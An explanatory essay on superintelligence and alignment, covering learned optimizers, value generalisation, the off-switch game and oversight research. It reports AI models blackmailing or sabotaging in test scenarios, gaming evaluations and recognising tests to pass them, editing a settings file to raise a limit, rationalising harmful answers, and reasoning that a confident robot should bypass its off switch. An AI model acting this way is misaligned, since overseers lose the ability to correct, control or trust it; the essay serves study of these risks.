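Some apparent differences in kind are differences in knowledge. *Universal Intelligence* describes the psychologist Raymond Cattell's distinction between fluid intelligence, used for unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has built up. A village pharmacist with today's reference books could cure diseases that the cleverest doctor in ancient Rome could not. The Roman doctor would have thought this miraculous, but could have learned to do it.

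Much human expertise is stored in this way. Sotala draws on research that describes expertise as a set of mental representations, built through practice and feedback, that let an expert recognise a situation and know what to do. In one case, a fire crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire when the lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out. The floor then collapsed. The main fire had been in a basement nobody knew about. The lieutenant first attributed the decision to extrasensory perception, but later worked out that the room had been too hot and too quiet for a kitchen fire.

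An AI system could store far more of these patterns than a person, and it can combine them with reasoning, as AlphaZero does when it searches ahead. If a superintelligence's advantage came mostly from stored knowledge, people could learn some of that knowledge from good explanations. Better reasoning would be harder to teach, because the explanations might be too complicated to follow.

Practice produces expertise only when there is good feedback. Sotala cites a 1992 review in which weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges performed well, while parole officers, clinical psychologists and stockbrokers did not. Weather forecasters face the same kind of task every day and soon learn whether they were right. A faster mind would also struggle to gain expertise in fields where results are late or ambiguous, unless it found a way to create better feedback.

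### Why clever people don't make themselves cleverer

If intelligence can improve itself, people should show some sign of it. The economist Bryan Caplan objected in a post for Econlib (2013) that clever adults don't become more intelligent over time, even if they spend their lives studying intelligence. He added that self-reinforcing processes eventually level off.

Readers answered that people have no good way to modify their brains, whereas a machine could edit its source code. Others said that people do improve in ways IQ tests miss, since they learn how to study and use pencil and paper. A process that levels off can still do so far above where it began, just as nuclear weapons have a maximum yield that nothing in the animal world comes near.

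The replies weaken Caplan's analogy without showing that machines will succeed. The Darwin Gödel Machine edited its own code, but it added only modest features. A language model's abilities lie mainly in its billions of weights. Being able to change them doesn't help a system that can't identify which ones to change, just as surgeons can operate on brains but don't know where to cut to make a patient better at physics.

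### What being digital changes

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds, all of which grow as computers improve. The table shows how each might help with the three abilities.

| Advantage | Learning | Choosing what to find out | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster input and output | Read a whole field in hours | See what others have already answered | Compare a claim with many sources |
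| Faster thinking | Fit more practice into a day | Weigh more options before acting | Recheck more often |
| Larger working memory | Keep more examples in view | Connect distant findings | Follow a very long argument |
| Moving to other computers | Keep old skills on a bigger machine | Spend more computing on hard choices | Repeat a calculation on different hardware |
| Exact copying | Try several methods from the same start | Pursue many questions at once | Test a change on a copy first |
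| Shared experience | Learn from every copy's practice | Avoid repeating experiments | Collect examples of rare errors |

Most of these give a mind more of something people already have, sometimes much more. Hall worked out that a machine thinking a thousand times faster than a person could take a university course in ten minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks.

Exact copying is a better candidate for a difference in kind. A student who wants to know whether she learns more by rereading or by testing herself can't take the same course twice from the same starting point. A digital system could improve its own way of learning through a controlled experiment in which it gives two copies of itself the same material, changes only the method, compares the results and discards the worse copy. Researchers can run such trials on groups of different people, but not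 on exact copies of one person.

Copying helps much less with checking answers, because copies tend to make the same mistakes. By the formula for effective votes, even a million copies whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to no more than 1.25 independent checkers. A group of human experts with different training might catch an error that every copy missed. A digital system would have to make its copies differ or use a check that doesn't depend on their judgement, such as an experiment.

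Copies of an AI system could also share experience in ways that people can't. If a thousand copies each worked for one day and pooled what they learned, each would gain the experience of nearly four years of five-day weeks. Human colleagues can pass on only what they can put into words or demonstrate. But a recording of an experience can leave out what mattered. If a driver brakes because of a noise that the camera didn't pick up, a system that learns from the video may learn to brake at the wrong time. The copies would also need a working method of continual learning, or the pooled lessons would damage their older skills.

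Being limited may even have helped people. Genewein and colleagues describe Neil Lawrence's argument that people take in and pass on information so slowly that they have to form simple, deep models of the world. A machine that can store every detail has less need for abstractions, and might be worse at forming them. Training on human writing seems to give AI systems many human abstractions, but it's unclear whether such training will be enough when a problem requires a new one.

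### Limits that apply to every mind

Some limits would remain at any level of intelligence. A child who plays noughts and crosses carefully can't lose to a superintelligence, and nobody can predict a fair coin toss correctly more than half the time on average. So how far a superintelligence could outperform people depends on how much room for improvement a task has.

Light takes about 0.07 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth. To a mind that thought a million times faster than a person, that delay would be like a 19-hour wait. If such a mind spread across the planet, its parts would have to work fairly independently. Physics also sets a minimum energy for erasing information and a maximum amount of information that a given space can hold, though today's computers are very far from either limit.

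Experiments are a tighter limit. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however quickly somebody analyses the data. By Amdahl's law, that wait limits how much even instant thinking could speed up the research overall. Simulations can replace some experiments, but only if people or machines already understand the system well enough to simulate it. Running experiments in parallel also helps, unless each one depends on the result of the last. Choosing better experiments can save much more time, as it did for the programmer looking for one faulty change.

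For some problems, the number of possible solutions also grows much faster than computing power. With *n* yes-or-no choices there are 2ⁿ combinations, so a computer a thousand times faster can try all the combinations for only about ten more choices in the same time. Genewein and colleagues point out that such limits usually apply to the hardest cases, and that approximate methods often do well with far less computing. AlphaZero, for example, plays superhuman chess without examining every possible game. A system that couldn't solve a problem exactly might still find a much better answer than any person had.

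Forecasting has a similar limit. Small errors in measuring the weather grow until the forecast is useless. If an error doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend a good forecast by only about 20 days. Societies may be even harder to predict, since people react to the forecasts. Sotala accepts that these limits are real but sees no reason to think people are close to them.

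Logic also sets limits, including on what a system can prove about itself. But general limits rarely settle whether a specific achievement is possible. According to Genewein and colleagues, we can't tell from them whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the climate to its pre-industrial state.

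## What do these abilities mean for keeping a superintelligence aligned?

A superintelligence that could cure ageing would be useful only if it tried to do so by means that people would accept. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. The three abilities can make alignment harder, because people have fewer chances to notice that a system has the wrong goal when it works out how to learn, chooses what to find out and checks its decisions by itself.

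### How training can produce a goal that nobody chose

Suppose an agent learns to find its way through mazes and gets a reward for reaching a door. Every door in its training is red. Someone then puts it in a maze with blue doors and a few red chairs. The agent may go to a door, or it may find its way just as skilfully to a chair. Reaching a door and reaching something red always earned the same reward in training, so you couldn't tell from its scores which goal it had learned.

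Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave a version of this example in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible plans or actions for the ones that score best on an objective stored inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Training is an optimizer, since it searches for weights that earn high scores. The trained network may only follow habits that worked, or it may have learned to search through plans itself, in which case it needs some way to score them. Developers write the objective that training uses, but they don't write the one inside the network, which is whatever happened to go with high scores.

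Evolution is a rough analogy. It favoured ancestors who left many descendants, and eventually produced brains that can plan. People use those brains to pursue other goals, and some decide not to have children.

Varied training makes a learned search more likely, according to a simple model in the paper. It measures the work that training does in bits, where each bit halves the set of strategies still under consideration. Training has P bits to spread over N kinds of situation, each needing a different strategy. It can also spend f(x) of those bits on building a search that contributes x bits in every situation. Each situation then gets:

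(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose training has P = 1,000 bits to divide equally among the kinds of situation a system faces, and building in a search uses 200 of them but adds 10 bits for each kind. With 10 kinds of situation, each gets 100 bits without the search and 90 with it. With 100 kinds, each gets 10 bits without the search and 18 with it, so training does better with the search. Variety also helps a system learn how to learn, so the training that best teaches this may also be the most likely to give the system an objective of its own.

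Hubinger and colleagues worried most about a system that understands what training rewards and behaves accordingly to protect a different objective of its own. Its scores would be perfect, so training would have nothing to correct.

### Would such a system have a steady goal?

This was all theory in 2019, when Hubinger and colleagues thought that no existing system was a dangerous optimizer and described the conditions that produce one as "very poorly understood". They also assumed that a system that searches will pursue a consistent objective, but admitted that this might be wrong.

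Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, question that assumption. They gave models the same tasks many times and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a bias of 3 and no variance. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has no bias and a variance of 9. Both have an average squared error of 9, but only the first looks like it is consistently aiming at the wrong thing.

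As the models reasoned or acted for longer, variance accounted for a larger share of their error. Larger models became more consistent on easy questions but not on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal.

The study's leading models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, date from 2025, and a multiple-choice science question gives a model little chance to pursue its own goal. The study also found that combining several attempts made the errors more consistent, because averaging removes variance but not bias. Good self-validation would probably have the same effect, removing a system's random errors before its systematic ones.

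In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, now at Anthropic, returned to the 2019 argument. Hubinger thought most language models of the time were fairly well aligned, and had become less worried that learning to predict text would by itself produce a misaligned agent. Hubinger's estimate of the chance of a catastrophic problem from that source had fallen from 5–10% to 1–5%. Hubinger worried more about reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business, and had put that risk at 20–25% in early 2024. Money, influence and staying switched on help with nearly all of these tasks, so training would reward an agent for seeking them.

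Hubinger said this hadn't happened because developers had done too little training of that kind. That may be true, but it also means the good behaviour of models so far isn't evidence against the prediction.

### How well trained values carry over

Language models can have a version of the red-door problem. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models can go through identical alignment training and still adopt different values, because they had earlier trained on different documents about how an AI should behave. In effect, the documents gave the models different priors.

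Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, measured what helps good behaviour generalise. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could get its way by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime, and it misbehaved 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down very similar temptations lowered this only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

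Training on conversations in which the model advised a *person* with an ethical dilemma worked as well as training on the best of those examples, with one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on these conversations also did better on a broader audit, even though they looked much less like the test. Training on close copies of the test raised the test score without improving the audit results, so the test became less useful to developers and the original problem largely remained.

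The better habits survived further reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested rewards for harmful behaviour. They taught gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small OpenAI model, to follow five rules, including avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. After 60 training steps, it gave harmful answers to 60% of these requests, compared with 82% for the same model without the rules. After 120 steps, the two rates were about the same.

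The rules did affect how the model reasoned. Its reasoning included a claim that the rules didn't apply before 92% of its harmful answers, compared with 34% for the model without the rules. In one case, the justification was that a home-made knife was "just a small weapon". Models with the rules also learned to cheat on coding tasks when cheating was rewarded, though they cheated less than the original model on written tasks unlike those in training.

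This result comes from one small model trained with deliberately bad rewards, so a leading model's values might change less. But a superintelligence that kept learning after its release would continue to receive rewards that nobody had designed, and some would favour breaking its rules.

### Why almost any goal makes information useful

I. J. Good's theorem about free evidence applies whatever an agent is trying to achieve. An agent trying to cure a disease and one trying to sell timeshares can both expect to do better if they know more. Information, like money and electricity, is what researchers call an instrumental goal, meaning that it helps with many other goals. A capable agent may therefore look for facts that nobody asked it to find.

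It is especially useful for an agent to know how people will assess its work. Suppose an agent can do a task properly, which earns full marks 70% of the time, or fake the result, which earns full marks only if nobody inspects the work. If there is a 30% chance of no inspection, the agent does better to work properly. But if it could find out beforehand whether anyone would inspect the work, it could fake the result only when nobody would, and its expected mark would rise from 0.70 to 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79. An agent could seek this information without any ill will, much as an honest student reads the mark scheme. In August 2026 the evaluation group METR reported that AI agents involved in a security incident that July seemed mainly to be trying to find out how they were being scored.

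*MISR*, by Fronsdal and Lindner (2024), was an early set of tests in this area. In one task, an agent had more problems to solve than its message limit allowed, and had to discover that it could raise the limit by editing a settings file. In other tasks, it explored an unfamiliar computer system, either to answer particular questions or to prepare for later ones. Fronsdal and Lindner included the exploration tasks partly because seeking knowledge can be a step towards seeking power. Only the most capable models did well, and none passed the hardest versions.

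The tests showed whether an agent could find useful information, but not whether it would look for information it should not have. Mary Phuong and colleagues, whose earlier work MISR had extended, later evaluated leading models for stealth and situational awareness, according to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. Situational awareness includes a model's knowledge of whether it is being tested.

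In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues describe how Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well on 100% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests. The result was unreliable because the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When researchers partly suppressed a pattern in its internal activity associated with recognising tests, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 could tell from the scenarios alone that it was being tested, so keeping the scoring criteria secret may do little to stop a system that is good at inference from working out how to pass.

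### Checking facts and checking values

An AI system could confirm, with perfect accuracy, that it was achieving a goal nobody wanted it to have. Similarly, a satnav set to the wrong Newport can check every turn against its map, make no mistake about the roads, and confirm that it has arrived.

Factual mistakes tend to show up eventually, as when a bridge collapses. A system with the wrong goal gets no such warning, because it judges results by that goal. Schmidhuber's self-improving machine had the same weakness. Better self-validation could even hide the problem from people by removing the blunders that would have made them look more closely.

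A system can still find some faults in its own values, such as conflicting goals. But if its goal is to do what people want, most of the evidence about whether it is succeeding has to come from people.

### When an agent should let people stop it

An agent with a fixed goal usually has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it places no value on its own survival. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, works out when an agent would do better not to disable its off switch.

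In the game, a robot's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it isn't sure whether the action it is considering would be good or bad for them. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance the action is worth +2 to the person and a 40% chance it is worth −2, and that the person knows which.

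| | Action is good (60%) | Action is bad (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +2 | −2 | 0.4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the person | +2 | 0 | 1.2 |

If the person always decides correctly, they stop the action only when it would do harm, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action might help or might do harm. The person's decision works like a free test, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their proof closely parallels the one for free evidence.

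The benefit shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. At 99%, acting is worth 1.96 and waiting 1.98, a difference of only 0.02. People also make mistakes. If the person is equally likely to misjudge good and bad actions, then in this example:

gain from waiting over acting = 2 × (chance that the action is bad − chance that the person is wrong)

When the robot is 60% sure, it should still consult someone who is wrong 10% of the time. When it is 99% sure, waiting would lower its expected value by 0.18, so by its own estimate it should bypass the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery, which shouldn't give the child an off button. A later paper, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), extends the analysis to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error.

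Adults might look rather like the toddler to a superintelligence. If it really was right more often than they were, ignoring them would produce better results on average. But its confidence might be misplaced. Suppose the robot is 99% sure of its actions but only 60% of them are good. It acts every time and averages 0.4, whereas it would have averaged 1.0 by waiting for the person who is wrong 10% of the time.

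A well-calibrated robot would have been only 60% sure and would have waited. So an AI system that knows when it may be wrong is safer as well as more accurate, and it has its own reason to accept correction. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justified was less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

The game also leaves out other ways to learn what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself. An agent very good at finding things out would have many such sources.

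A more basic difficulty is that the robot has to care what is best for the person. If training had instead given it the goal of reaching red things, it would learn nothing from the person's objection about how to reach them. It could be perfectly calibrated about what people want and still have a reason to disable the switch.

Developers can instead try to train a model to accept correction even when it is confident. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which *Constitutional adapters* (2026) quotes, gives safety priority over the model's own ethical judgement, mainly because the company worries that "our efforts to give Claude good enough ethical values will fail". This approach doesn't rely on the model's estimate of who is more likely to be right. But the priority on safety, like the ethical values, has to be instilled through training, and the model could learn from later rewards to find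 arguments for not following it.

### How people could check work they couldn't do

A system that honestly reported how unsure it was of each conclusion would help people decide which ones to check. Suppose it reaches 1,000 conclusions, of which 20 are wrong, and people have time to check 50. If they choose at random, they will find one error on average. If they check the 50 that the system is least sure of, they will find every error in that group, which might be 15 of the 20.

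Overseers still have to recognise an error when they see it. Hubinger considers this the central difficulty in overseeing a system more intelligent than they are, because they have no right answer to compare with its work. In late 2025, he thought people could still read through what the best models were doing and understand it. Since then, GPT-6 Astra has exposed errors in physicists' answer keys, though the physicists could still confirm the errors.

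One proposal is to have AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this with questions about stories that the judges weren't shown. Two models that had the story argued for different answers and could quote from it. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. This is encouraging, but the judges could have understood the story if they had read it, and software confirmed that the quotations were real. A judge who couldn't follow the subject at all would have much less basis for choosing an answer.

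Researchers can also practise on models with faults they planted. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. This is good evidence that people can find a goal a model doesn't reveal, though a superintelligence might hide one better.

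AI systems can also do some of the safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train faults such as deception and flattery out of other models. Across ten faults, the agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The improvements held on a test the agents hadn't optimized for and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the agents human ideas to start from made no difference.

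Standard tests already existed for all ten faults, so nobody had to rely on an agent's claim that a method worked. Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly for that reason, and cite a warning that automated research could be dangerous where fallible human judgement is the only check against accepting a mistake. Human judgement is also the only check on whether a plan for the next fifty years is good for people.

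Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other models can read it for signs of trouble. This is one of the main ways to supervise models, and it is getting weaker. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the experiments by Khursheed and colleagues, monitors also caught a smaller share of coding cheats when the models had learned the rules.

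Lindsey's team at Anthropic is therefore putting more effort into methods that inspect a model's internal activity. Hubinger sees no fundamental reason why these methods would stop working as models improve, since a more capable model may be better at acting aligned without being better at keeping the pretence out of its thoughts. The work on Sonnet 4.5 is an early success, but the researchers only partly suppressed the model's awareness that it was being tested, so its true rate of misbehaviour may have been higher than 8%.
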